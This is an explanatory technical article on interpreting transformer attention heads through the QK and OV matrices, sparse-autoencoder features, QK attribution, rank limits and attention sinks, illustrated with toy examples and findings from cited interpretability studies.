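# Interpreting the query, key, value and output matrices of transformer attention as operations on features

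## What an attention layer computes

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. It alternates between two types of layer: attention layers, which carry information from one place in the text to another, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process the information at each place separately. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, and each head uses four matrices of learned numbers, called the query, key, value and output matrices. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out from a network's internals how it produces its behaviour, are particularly interested in these matrices because they stay fixed after training. Anything researchers can learn from the matrices alone therefore holds for every text the model processes.

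### Tokens, the residual stream and logits

A model handles text as tokens: whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trained a small transformer in order to take it apart, and its dimensions are convenient for illustration. It has a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens, takes in up to 512 of them at once, and has four layers, each made of an attention layer with six heads followed by an MLP layer with 3,072 hidden units. (Usage is loose here: "layer" can mean the pair or either half.)

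Each token first becomes a vector of 768 numbers, its column in an embedding matrix $W_E$. This vector starts the residual stream, which has one vector per token position that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. At any depth, the vector at a position equals the token's embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds its negative.

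After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the vector at each position into 50,277 numbers called logits, one per token in the vocabulary. A softmax exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials to give probabilities for the next token. Raising a token's logit makes that token more likely.

Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. A model with no layers applies $W_U W_E$ to the current token, so at best it can learn a table of which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Adding MLP layers would not give the model access to other tokens, because MLPs work on one position at a time.

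### One head, step by step

Let $x_i$ be the residual stream vector at position $i$, the position doing the reading, and $x_j$ the vector at some position $j$ that it may read from. The head computes a query at the reading position, and a key and a value at every position it could read from:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j .$$

In the four-layer model, each of these is a vector of 128 numbers, so the head works in a much smaller space than the residual stream. The shapes are as follows.

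| Matrix | Shape | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $W_E$ | 768 × 50,277 | a token | the starting residual stream vector |
| $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ (a set for each head) | 128 × 768 | a residual stream vector | a query, key or value |
| $W_O$ (one for each head) | 768 × 128 | a mixture of values | a vector to add to the residual stream |
| $W_U$ | 50,277 × 768 | the final residual stream vector | logits |

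Next comes the attention score for the pair of positions, the dot product of query and key divided by the square root of the head dimension $d_h = 128$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} .$$

In *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, Vaswani et al. (2017) gave a statistical reason for dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d_h}$. If the entries of $q$ and $k$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_h$, so with 128 dimensions its typical size is about 11. Vaswani et al. suspected that scores this large would push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish and training stalls.

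A causal mask then sets $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity wherever $j$ comes after $i$. Without it the model could look ahead at the very tokens it is learning to predict. The softmax turns the remaining scores into the attention pattern, a set of weights that sum to one for each reading position:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{j' \le i} e^{s_{ij'}}} .$$

For instance, scores of 3, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Without the division by $\sqrt{128}$, the same scores would be roughly 34, 11 and 0, and the softmax would give the second and third tokens together less than a billionth of the weight.

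The head uses these weights to average the values, giving $r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$. The output matrix maps the result back to 768 dimensions, and the layer adds $W_O r_i$ to the residual stream at position $i$. All six heads do this in parallel from the same input.

Vaswani and colleagues wrote the last step differently. In their version the layer stacks the results of all its heads into one long vector and multiplies it by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut that large matrix into blocks, one per head, and the product falls apart into a sum:

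$$\sum_h W_O^{(h)} r_i^{(h)} .$$

The two forms are equivalent, but the sum shows that the heads in a layer do not interact, so each head's contribution can be studied separately. Research on efficient inference uses the same fact. *PeekKV* (Go and Park, 2026) passes the change in a head's result through that head's block of $W_O$ to estimate how much deleting a given token from memory would change the residual stream.

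The formulas above omit normalisation and position. Before each layer, the model rescales the residual stream vector to a standard size (Bushnaq and colleagues use RMSNorm). The scores also have to depend on the tokens' positions, so this model uses rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that grows with position.

### Where to read and what to write

The attention pattern is the easiest part of a head's computation to inspect, since it is a grid showing how much each position reads from each earlier one. Vaswani and colleagues remarked that attention "could yield more interpretable models", and researchers soon took these patterns as explanations, encouraged by heads that linked verbs to their objects or "her" to "lawyer". *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) recounts how experiments from 2019 onwards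 undermined that reading and led the field towards intervening on heads. Attention patterns also don't show which properties of the two tokens produced a high weight or what information moved as a result, and finding out requires examining the matrices.

Elhage and colleagues got there by substituting the definitions of query, key and value into the formulas for the score and the write. The score becomes

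$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K \, x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK} \, x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}},$$

and what the head adds at position $i$ becomes

$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} \, W_O W_V \, x_j = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} \, W_{OV} \, x_j .$$

The four matrices affect the model only through two products. $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ determines which positions the head attends to, and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ determines what it outputs from them. The queries, keys and values are intermediate results. Without RoPE, applying the same rotation to $W_Q$ and $W_K$ would change every query and key but leave all attention scores the same. Questions about $W_{QK}$ therefore have definite answers, while it makes little sense to ask what a single coordinate of a query represents.

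Both products are 768 × 768 matrices, but their rank is at most 128 because the head has only 128 dimensions. Running a model in this form would be inefficient, since each product has 589,824 entries and its two factors have only 196,608 together. McCormick argues in *Patterns and Messages* that the more efficient factored form has shaped how people teach attention and has hidden a simpler picture, in which $W_{OV} x_j$ is a message available at position $j$ and the attention pattern sets how much of it arrives at position $i$.

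A head that Elhage and colleagues found in a one-layer model without MLPs shows the separate roles of $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$. When the current token is "K" and "Israel" came earlier, $W_{QK}$ gives that pair a high score, and $W_{OV}$ maps the vector for "Israel" to an output that raises the logit of "nes". This helps the model produce "Knesset", the name of the Israeli parliament.

The separation also limits what a head can do, which causes errors. Suppose one head helps with both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". $W_{OV}$ acts on the vector for "keep" in the same way whether the current token is "in" or "at", so it raises both "mind" and "bay" in either case. This also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues frequently saw such mistakes in the weights of their one-layer models. This is fairly good evidence that the split is more than a convenient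 way to write the algebra, at least in models that small, where no other layer can correct the error.

With the attention pattern and the normalisation's rescaling factor held fixed, a head's write is linear in the residual stream. If $x_j$ is a sum of several parts, the write is the sum of what the head would have written for each part alone, and doubling a part doubles its contribution. All the head's remaining nonlinearity comes from computing the pattern, which takes a product of two residual stream vectors and applies a softmax. Elhage and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which a model is run once to record every attention pattern, then run again using the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones. If the model has only attention layers, the logits on the second run are a linear function of the tokens. Adding MLP layers makes the model as a whole nonlinear, but each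 head's write is still linear in the residual stream.

### Heads that share keys and values

In many current models, heads share key and value matrices. When a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens and must load them again for each new token, which takes much of the time. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) introduced grouped-query attention, which reduces this loading by having several query heads share one key head and one value head. They converted T5 XXL, a large model at the time, to eight such groups and retrained it briefly. The time per sample fell from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds, while the average score across summarisation, translation and question-answering tests fell from 47.2 to 47.1.

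According to Go and Park, most open-weight models now use grouped-query attention. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a much larger model than the one above. The larger model has a residual stream of 2,880 dimensions, and each layer has 64 query heads of dimension 64 and 8 key-value heads, so eight query heads share each key-value head.

The algebra of the previous section still applies, because every query head keeps its own $W_Q$ and its own block of $W_O$, and hence its own $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$. But the eight heads in a group share $W_K$ and $W_V$. If $W_K$ maps some property of a token to zero, that property cannot affect how much any of the eight heads attends to the token. If $W_V$ maps the property to zero, none of them can pass it on.

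### Features and superposition

So far $x$ has been a list of 768 numbers, and the individual numbers need not mean anything. One could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust every matrix that touches it, and get a model with identical behaviour. Interpretability researchers therefore look for meaning in directions. A feature is a direction (or a small subspace) in a model's activations, the vectors it computes along the way, that is active when some property of the text holds. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, give as examples of such properties "is written in French" and "mentions a dog". The working assumption, known as the linear representation hypothesis, is that an activation vector is approximately a weighted sum,

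$$x \approx \sum_a f_a \, u_a ,$$

where $u_a$ is the direction of feature $a$ and $f_a$ is how strongly it is active. In a French sentence about a dog, both of those features would have a positive $f_a$ and nearly all others would be at zero.

A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model plausibly needs many more features than that. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. A small example, though with large overlaps, is three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength $t$, then reading along the three directions gives $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. Replacing negative readings with zero recovers all three features exactly. But if all three are active with equal strength, their vectors cancel and every reading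 is zero. Superposition therefore works only if features are rarely active together.

In an attention head, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are linear maps with no step that sets negative readings to zero, so some of this interference between features can get into the scores and the values.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network for finding features nobody has named in advance. It takes in an activation vector, computes strengths for a large set of learned directions, and rebuilds the vector from those directions. Training penalises error in the rebuilt vector, and either penalises the use of many directions at once or caps their number. For the French sentence about a dog, a good SAE would rebuild the 768 numbers from a handful of active directions, ideally including one for French and one for dogs. Researchers have trained SAEs with 16 million directions on GPT-4 and 34 million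 on Claude 3 Sonnet, though only about 12 million of the latter were ever active. Shi and colleagues caution against treating these numbers, which are the sizes of fitted dictionaries, as counts of the features a model has.

A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it uses a few active features to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, instead of reconstructing its own input. For example, one feature might activate when the directions for French and for dogs are both present, and write a direction that raises the logit of "chien". Transcoders make it simple to trace how one feature contributes to another in a later layer. The direct contribution is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a fixed number, the dot product of the direction it writes and the direction the later feature reads. This number describes the model only to the extent that the transcoders approximate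 it well. The calculation also takes every attention pattern as given, as Shi and colleagues note, so it cannot explain why a head read from one token and not another.

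## How query and key matrices match pairs of features

Explaining why a head reads from one token and not another requires breaking the attention score into parts. The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each of $x_i$ and $x_j$ when the other is fixed. So if both vectors are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position, just as $(a+b)(c+d)$ expands into four products.

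### Multiplying out the score

A sparse autoencoder supplies such a sum. It also adds a constant vector $\beta$, its bias, to everything it rebuilds, and it misses some part $\varepsilon_i$ of each vector, its error. Including both makes the equation exact:

$$x_i = \sum_a f_{i,a}\, u_a + \beta + \varepsilon_i .$$

Here $f_{i,a}$ is the activation of feature $a$ at position $i$. Substituting this for both vectors in the score gives

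$$s_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} f_{i,a}\, f_{j,b}\, P_{ab} \;+\; \text{bias terms} \;+\; \text{error terms}, \qquad P_{ab} = \frac{u_a^\top W_{QK}\, u_b}{\sqrt{d_h}} .$$

Each term in the double sum is the activation of a feature at the reading position, times the activation of a feature at a position that position may read from, times a fixed pair weight $P_{ab}$. The pair weight depends only on the trained matrices and the two features' directions. Together, the two features raise the score if the weight is positive and lower it if the weight is negative.

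*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) calls this decomposition QK attribution. The method computes every term for one head and one pair of positions, then lists the terms by size. With fifty features active at each position there are 2,500 feature pairs, so the method is useful only if a few of them dominate. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) had already applied the same expansion to a small transformer trained on the board game Othello, and *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) had applied it to GPT-2 Small.

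### A toy head

In an invented example, a head attends from the second "Aunt" in the text "We were visiting Aunt Sally and her neighbour Tom when Aunt". At that token, the feature "current token is Aunt" has activation 2 and the feature "a name is expected" has activation 1. At "Sally", "previous token was Aunt" has activation 2 and "is a name" has activation 1. At "Tom", only "is a name" is active, also at 1, and at "visiting" neither is active.

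Suppose the pair weight is 0.5 between "current token is Aunt" and "previous token was Aunt", 1 between "a name is expected" and "is a name", and 0 for the other two pairs. These weights include the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$, and the example has no bias or error terms.

| Token | Aunt with previous-Aunt | Name expected with name | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sally | 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 2 | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 | 3 |
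| Tom | 2 × 0 × 0.5 = 0 | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 |
| visiting | 2 × 0 × 0.5 = 0 | 1 × 0 × 1 = 0 | 0 |

The head prefers "Sally" for two separate reasons, and the expansion says how much each one contributes.

In GPT-2 Small, Ge and colleagues found a real counterpart to the first column. Their text was "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM." At the second "Web", an induction head (a head that finds what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token) attends to the first "M". Most of the largest contributions to the attention score came from pairing a "Web" feature at the second "Web" with a "previous token was Web" feature at the first "M".

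### Bias, error and normalisation

The query-side bias and a key-side feature together contribute $f_{j,b}\,\beta^\top W_{QK} u_b / \sqrt{d_h}$ to the attention score. This term doesn't depend on the current token, so it makes the head favor tokens with that feature in every context. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, Kamath and colleagues found heads whose query-side bias interacts with general name features, so these heads attend more to names whatever the current token is. Ge and colleagues describe a head in GPT-2 Small that attends to "[" and "]" regardless of the current token, which they attribute mainly to a bias.

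The opposite case pairs a query-side feature with the key-side bias. This adds nearly the same amount to the score of every token the head could read from. The softmax cancels any amount added equally to all the scores, so this term can be large and still have almost no effect on attention.

Some models also add learned constants to the queries and keys, and RoPE makes the effective $W_{QK}$ depend on the distance between the tokens. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) proves that a suitable transformation of the token vectors accounts for both effects, so that the attention score is a plain bilinear form in the transformed vectors.

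The error terms are a bigger problem because nobody has an interpretation for them. Splitting the query and key each into features, bias and error gives nine groups of terms, five of which involve an error. The losses from omitting error on each side also compound. If features and bias supply nine tenths of both the query and the key, in the directions that matter for this score, then the terms without error supply only 81% of the score. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, leave the error out of their analysis because they say a well-trained SAE captures the dominant structure. That may be true of the residual stream as a whole but not of the small part that a particular head reads.

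Normalisation comes between the residual stream and $W_Q$ and $W_K$, and it isn't linear. RMSNorm divides $x_i$ by its root-mean-square size $\rho_i$, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. The older layer normalisation also subtracts the vector's average and adds a learned bias. As Elhage and colleagues pointed out, all of this is a fixed linear map plus a constant, except for the division by a single number per vector. QK attribution treats that number as a constant, using the value it took on the actual text. With RMSNorm, each feature direction becomes

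$$\tilde u_{i,a} = \frac{\gamma \odot u_a}{\rho_i},$$

where $\gamma$ holds the learned constants and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The same happens on the key side, any bias in the normalisation joins $\beta$, and the terms still add up exactly to the score.

Fixing $\rho_i$ leaves out how deleting one feature rescales the rest of the vector. Suppose a vector consists of two perpendicular parts of lengths 4 and 3, so its length is 5. Normalisation scales the smaller part to 3/5 of the standard length. If the larger part is deleted, the smaller one grows to the full standard length, and every term that involves it grows by two thirds. Deleting a feature therefore doesn't change the score by exactly the sum of that feature's terms.

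Computing $\rho_i$ requires running the model on text. To work from the weights alone, Liu and Deng instead normalise each feature direction separately. They compared this with no normalisation across 128 heads of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and found that the two methods ranked features in much the same order, with average rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.985. The comparison doesn't test whether either method agrees with the normalisation that happens on real text.

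### Only the product of the two matrices matters

The pair weights contain $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through their product. Rotating queries and keys together leaves every score alone, but the freedom is much wider than rotation. Take any invertible $d_h \times d_h$ matrix $M$ and replace

$$W_Q \to M W_Q, \qquad W_K \to M^{-\top} W_K .$$

The new product is $W_Q^\top M^\top M^{-\top} W_K = W_Q^\top W_K$, the same as the original. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) notes that this also holds for heads with query and key biases if those biases transform along with the matrices.

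The toy head shows what this does to individual coordinates. With the score's scaling absorbed, a two-dimensional version of the head could have the query $(2, 1)$ at "Aunt" and the keys $(1, 1)$ for "Sally", $(0, 1)$ for "Tom" and $(0, 0)$ for "visiting". The dot products are 3, 1 and 0. It is tempting to read the second coordinate as "name", since both names have a 1 there. Now apply

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^{-\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

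The query becomes $(3, 1)$ and the keys become $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 0)$. The scores are still 3, 1 and 0, but "Sally" and "Tom" no longer share a coordinate. So a single coordinate of a query or key has no meaning of its own, and the scores don't lead training to favor either version.

Angles inside the head's space are also unreliable, because the change alters them. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product after scaling both to length one, so it runs from −1 to 1. For the keys of "Sally" and "Tom", it falls from 0.71 to 0 after the change. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) raises this objection against studies that compare heads by the cosines of vectors in their internal spaces. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) makes a similar point about gradients. Multiplying $W_Q$ by a constant and dividing $W_K$ by it preserves every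 score but shrinks one matrix's gradient and enlarges the other's, so a ranking of heads by gradient size can change while the model's behaviour doesn't.

This freedom also affects how researchers train feature-finding networks. Wynroe and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK Circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained two networks to produce queries and keys that reproduce a layer's attention patterns. If trained only to match the patterns, the networks could have learned arbitrarily rotated queries and keys, so Wynroe and Sharkey added a second objective that tied the networks' outputs to the model's actual queries and keys.

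Two common designs restrict the choice of $M$. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one $W_K$, so they must all use the same $M$. RoPE restricts it further because it rotates coordinates in pairs, with a different frequency for each pair. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) shows that any change that preserves the scores at every distance can only rotate and rescale within each pair. For a head with 128 dimensions, this reduces the number of free parameters from 16,384 to 128. Each RoPE pair can therefore be identified by its frequency, but the choice of the two coordinates within it is still arbitrary.

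### What the rank limit rules out

Writing $w^Q_r$ and $w^K_r$ for the $r$-th rows of $W_Q$ and $W_K$, the score is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_{r=1}^{d_h} \left(w^Q_r \cdot x_i\right)\left(w^K_r \cdot x_j\right).$$

So a head computes at most $d_h$ readings at each position and multiplies them in pairs. Changing the basis changes the readings but can't increase their number. *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (2026), a survey of 9,512 heads in fourteen models, lists 64-dimensional heads in a 768-dimensional residual stream for GPT-2 Small, and 128-dimensional heads in a 5,120-dimensional residual stream for Mistral Small 24B. In the Mistral model, at least 4,992 of the 5,120 dimensions on each side have no influence on a given head's scores. A feature that lies entirely within those dimensions has a pair weight of zero with every feature.

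Because a head discards so much, it can treat two features alike even if they are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for inspecting attention heads, reports an example in a Claude 3.5 Haiku head that helps answer multiple-choice questions. In the residual stream, a "correct answer" feature is almost perpendicular to several other features that mark content as relevant, but the head's $W_K$ maps it close to them.

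The limit also prevents a head from setting its pair weights independently. Suppose a head had to match each of 1,000 features with one counterpart, all with equal weight, and ignore every other combination. The table of pair weights would be a multiple of the 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrix, which has rank 1,000. A head with 128 dimensions can only approximate that table, and the approximation has to include unwanted weights between unrelated features.

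Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, trained a single attention head on lists of 16 vectors, each of which carried two random codes and a class label. A selector vector carried the codes of one item, and the head had to find that item and report its label. When the head had enough dimensions for both codes, each component of a code interacted mainly with its own counterpart. When the codes together needed more dimensions than the head had, components of different codes also interacted. Accuracy was still 99% in most settings, but it fell to about 85% for continuous codes with an eight-dimensional head. Lee and colleagues suggest that the softmax makes this interference tolerable because the right item only has to outscore the others. They leave open how often such interference occurs in real language models.

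### Matching is different from similarity

Attention is commonly described as a search for keys that resemble the query, but the tokens that produce a matching query and key need not resemble each other. If $W_{QK}$ were the identity matrix, the score would be the dot product of the two residual stream vectors, and tokens would attend to others like themselves. A trained $W_{QK}$ can instead pair one feature with a different one, as in the toy head, or give a negative weight to two related features. It also need not be symmetric, so "current token is Aunt" on the query side can match "previous token was Aunt" on the key side without the reverse being true.

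Luger and colleagues found a mid-layer head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends more to tokens unrelated to the current one than to related ones, a behaviour they call same-set suppression. In one test sentence it attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than to Modrić, although Modrić, not Messi, played for Real Madrid. To test this systematically, they generated 185 sentences that name five cities and then state that all five are in a certain country, when only four are. In 98% of the sentences, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

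They then looked for it in the head's queries and keys. They computed a query for each country in the phrase "The country X" and a key for each city in "The city X is well known", then subtracted the average query and the average key. The mean cosine similarity between a country and its own cities is +0.17 in the residual stream, but −0.47 between the country's query and those cities' keys. Between the country's query and the keys of cities in other countries, it is +0.01. So $W_Q$ and $W_K$ turn a weak positive similarity into a strong negative one, and the foreign city gets the most attention because the head lowers the scores of the other four.

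The size of a cosine depends on the head's coordinates, so the figure of −0.47 should be interpreted with some care. The sign of each dot product doesn't depend on them, and the result on the 185 sentences doesn't rely on cosines. Together, the signs and this result are good evidence that the head suppresses a country's own cities in sentences of this kind.

The pattern is less consistent in ordinary text. Some of the passages on which this head is most active mention no places, and in others it attends between places in the same region. Luger and colleagues used QK attribution to show that one confusing passage, about a trip to Zambia, did fit the pattern. The head was attending from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unremarkable "a". The largest term in the attribution paired an "Ivory Coast" feature on the query side with a "Zambian" feature on the key side. An earlier head had written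 the "Zambian" feature at the "a". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

With the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27, well above the value for Zambia but well below the original. Same-set suppression therefore can't fully explain this passage. The term between the two countries' features was also positive, whereas the average cosine between a country and foreign cities was close to zero. This may be because the head has a general attraction from countries to places, which subtracting the averages would have removed. Luger and colleagues think they have isolated only part of what the head does with places.

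### Several matches in the same head

The toy head's two matches also have a close parallel in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Kamath and colleagues gave the model a short text that mentions an "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". In the attention scores behind this completion, a "Mary" feature on the query side interacts with a "token after Mary" feature on the key side. Separately, a "name of aunt or uncle" feature on the query side interacts with the same feature on the key side. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", are weak.

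A head with only one dimension couldn't make both matches and keep the cross terms this weak. When $d_h = 1$, every pair weight is the product of one number for the query feature and one for the key feature, so $P_{11}P_{22} = P_{12}P_{21}$ for any two features on each side. If both matches have non-zero weight, both cross terms must too. Two independent matches therefore need a rank of at least 2. Kamath and colleagues call even this account "a dramatic oversimplification", because they saw several other kinds of interaction in the same scores, including the general preference for names that comes from the query-side bias.

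*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) reports a similar structure in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to" with the name that appears only once. The study split the scores of a head that attends to this name into interactions between features for the repeated name, the other name and the names' positions. Interactions between features of the same kind were clearly different from zero, and nearly all the others were close to zero.

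### What the expansion does not settle

The algebra works for any way of writing the residual stream as a sum, so it can't show which way is right. Suppose an SAE had learned a single feature "name of an aunt" for "Sally", equal to twice the "previous token was Aunt" direction plus the "is a name" direction. With activation 1, it would contribute 2 to the score through "current token is Aunt" and 1 through "a name is expected". The total is again 3, but the explanation is now that two query features match one key feature, where before there were two separate matches.

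When the study of the Mary and John sentences computed features by other methods, the interactions became less sparse and harder to interpret. *Copy Suppression* (2023) used no learned features and instead split a GPT-2 Small head's scores according to which earlier layer or head had written each part of the residual stream. Lee and colleagues found a related ambiguity when they divided a score between two subspaces, one for an object's place in a list and one for its identity. Where the subspaces overlapped, they attributed the shared part of the score to whichever one they removed first. A feature set gains some support from a sparse result with sensible labels, but none from the terms adding up to the correct score.

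Large terms can also cancel when feature directions overlap heavily, or when the features mostly undo a large bias. A score of 3 might be 2 + 1, as in the toy head, or it might be 40 + 35 − 72. In the second sum, a list ordered by size would put the −72 first, and removing only the 40 would change the score to −37. Each term is still arithmetically correct, but no single term explains the score.

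Pair weights taken straight from the matrices need a further check, because a large weight contributes nothing if the two features are never active together. Many other weights only add noise to scores too low to matter. Wynroe and Sharkey computed about 69 million weights for each of three layers of GPT-2 Small, covering every pair of query and key features for all twelve heads. They then trained a mask to delete as many weights as possible while preserving the attention patterns. The mask removed more than 99.9% of them, leaving between 25,000 and 51,000 per layer, and the patterns remained highly accurate. This supports the idea that relatively few pairs matter. However, training selected those pairs by their effect on attention, so the result doesn't show that sorting the weights by size would have found them.

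Comparing two tokens removes some of the clutter. To find out why a head attended to one name rather than another, *Copy Suppression* expanded the difference between their scores,

$$s_{ij} - s_{ij'} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\,(x_j - x_{j'})}{\sqrt{d_h}},$$

in which everything that the two tokens have in common drops out. In the toy head, the name features account for a third of Sally's score of 3. They contribute just as much to Tom's score, however, so the difference of 2 between "Sally" and "Tom" comes entirely from the match between "current token is Aunt" and "previous token was Aunt".

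## From match scores to attention patterns

A difference of 2 between two scores means that the head attends $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as much to "Sally" as to "Tom". Both weights have the same denominator in the softmax, so it drops out of their ratio:

$$\frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ij'}} = e^{\,s_{ij} - s_{ij'}} .$$

If "Sally", "Tom" and "visiting" are the only tokens the head can attend to, their scores of 3, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Deleting the feature "previous token was Aunt" at "Sally" lowers its score to 1, and the weights become 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. The head now attends equally to names whether or not they follow "Aunt". The weight on "Tom" nearly quadruples, although its score is still 1.

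The toy result has a parallel in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Kamath and colleagues gave the model a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". When they removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" from the keys of selected heads, the model stopped completing the text with "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

How much a given change in score matters depends on the other tokens. One can write a token's weight as

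$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_{ij} - m_{ij})}}, \qquad m_{ij} = \log \sum_{j' \neq j} e^{\,s_{ij'}},$$

where $m_{ij}$ measures the combined competition. Adding 2 to Sally's score takes her weight from 0.42 to 0.84, but the same addition would take a token from 0.99 only to 0.999. With 1,000 more tokens in the text, each with a score of 0, Sally's weight would be 0.02 in spite of her score of 3.

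### What the softmax cancels

Suppose that part of the score, $c_i$, depends only on the reading position, so that $s_{ij} = c_i + t_{ij}$. Then

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{c_i} e^{t_{ij}}}{\sum_{j'} e^{c_i} e^{t_{ij'}}} = \frac{e^{t_{ij}}}{\sum_{j'} e^{t_{ij'}}},$$

and $c_i$ has no effect on the pattern, however large it is. GPT-2, which adds learned biases $b_Q$ and $b_K$ to its queries and keys, shows which terms this removes. Its score, before scaling, is

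$$(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j) + (W_Q x_i)\cdot b_K + b_Q\cdot(W_K x_j) + b_Q\cdot b_K .$$

The second and fourth terms are the same for every $j$, so they cancel. The key bias therefore does not affect GPT-2's attention. The third term stays because it varies with the token at position $j$. It works like the query-side bias that makes some heads attend more to names, whatever the query token is.

### Competition between tokens

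A head can follow the rule "attend to A if present, otherwise B" by scoring A above B. Suppose A scores 12, B scores 8, and 100 other tokens score 0. When A is present, it gets 98% of the attention and B gets 2%. When A is absent, B gets 97%. In both cases, B's score is 8 and a QK attribution for B lists the same terms.

Luger and colleagues note that they could not see this kind of logic in their own work because they examined one pair of tokens at a time. They would like to know how often heads use it. Kamath and colleagues have attributions for every position, including negative terms, but no automatic way to identify the ones that lowered a competitor's score. Comparing two tokens' scores helps if one already knows which competitor matters. In a long text, the main competitors may be hundreds of tokens with middling scores, and then no single comparison explains the attention weight.

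### Attention sinks

A head's attention weights must sum to one even when nothing in the text is useful to the head. In most trained transformers, the head then attends mainly to the first token, which is often a marker for the beginning of the text. Researchers call a token that collects attention this way an attention sink.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe. Otherwise the head attends to the beginning marker, which acts as the attention sink. In the text they examined, the marker had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest, so the head adds very little to the residual stream when it attends to the marker.

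Sinks take up a large share of attention. Barbero and colleagues measured how many heads in Meta's Llama 3.1 models give the first token an average weight of at least 0.8. The share was 46% in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. Attention maps of these models therefore largely show heads attending to a token with little content.

GPT-2's attention sink comes from the third term above, the dot product of the query bias and a key. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, found this term unusually large for the first position in most heads of the deeper layers. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, and the first MLP layer turns the first position's vector into one with a few extremely large coordinates. $W_K$ maps the result to a key that aligns with the query bias. Ran-Milo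 and colleagues then intervened on each part and measured how much attention the first position received from tokens in the second half of a text.

| Intervention | Average weight on the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 |
| Give the first position the second position's vector | 0.017 |
| Remove the first token's embedding but keep its position vector | 0.561 |

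The sink thus depends on the position and hardly at all on the token there. This mechanism can't explain sinks in all models, since many have no query bias, and models without learned position vectors also form sinks. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures produce the same pattern through different circuits.

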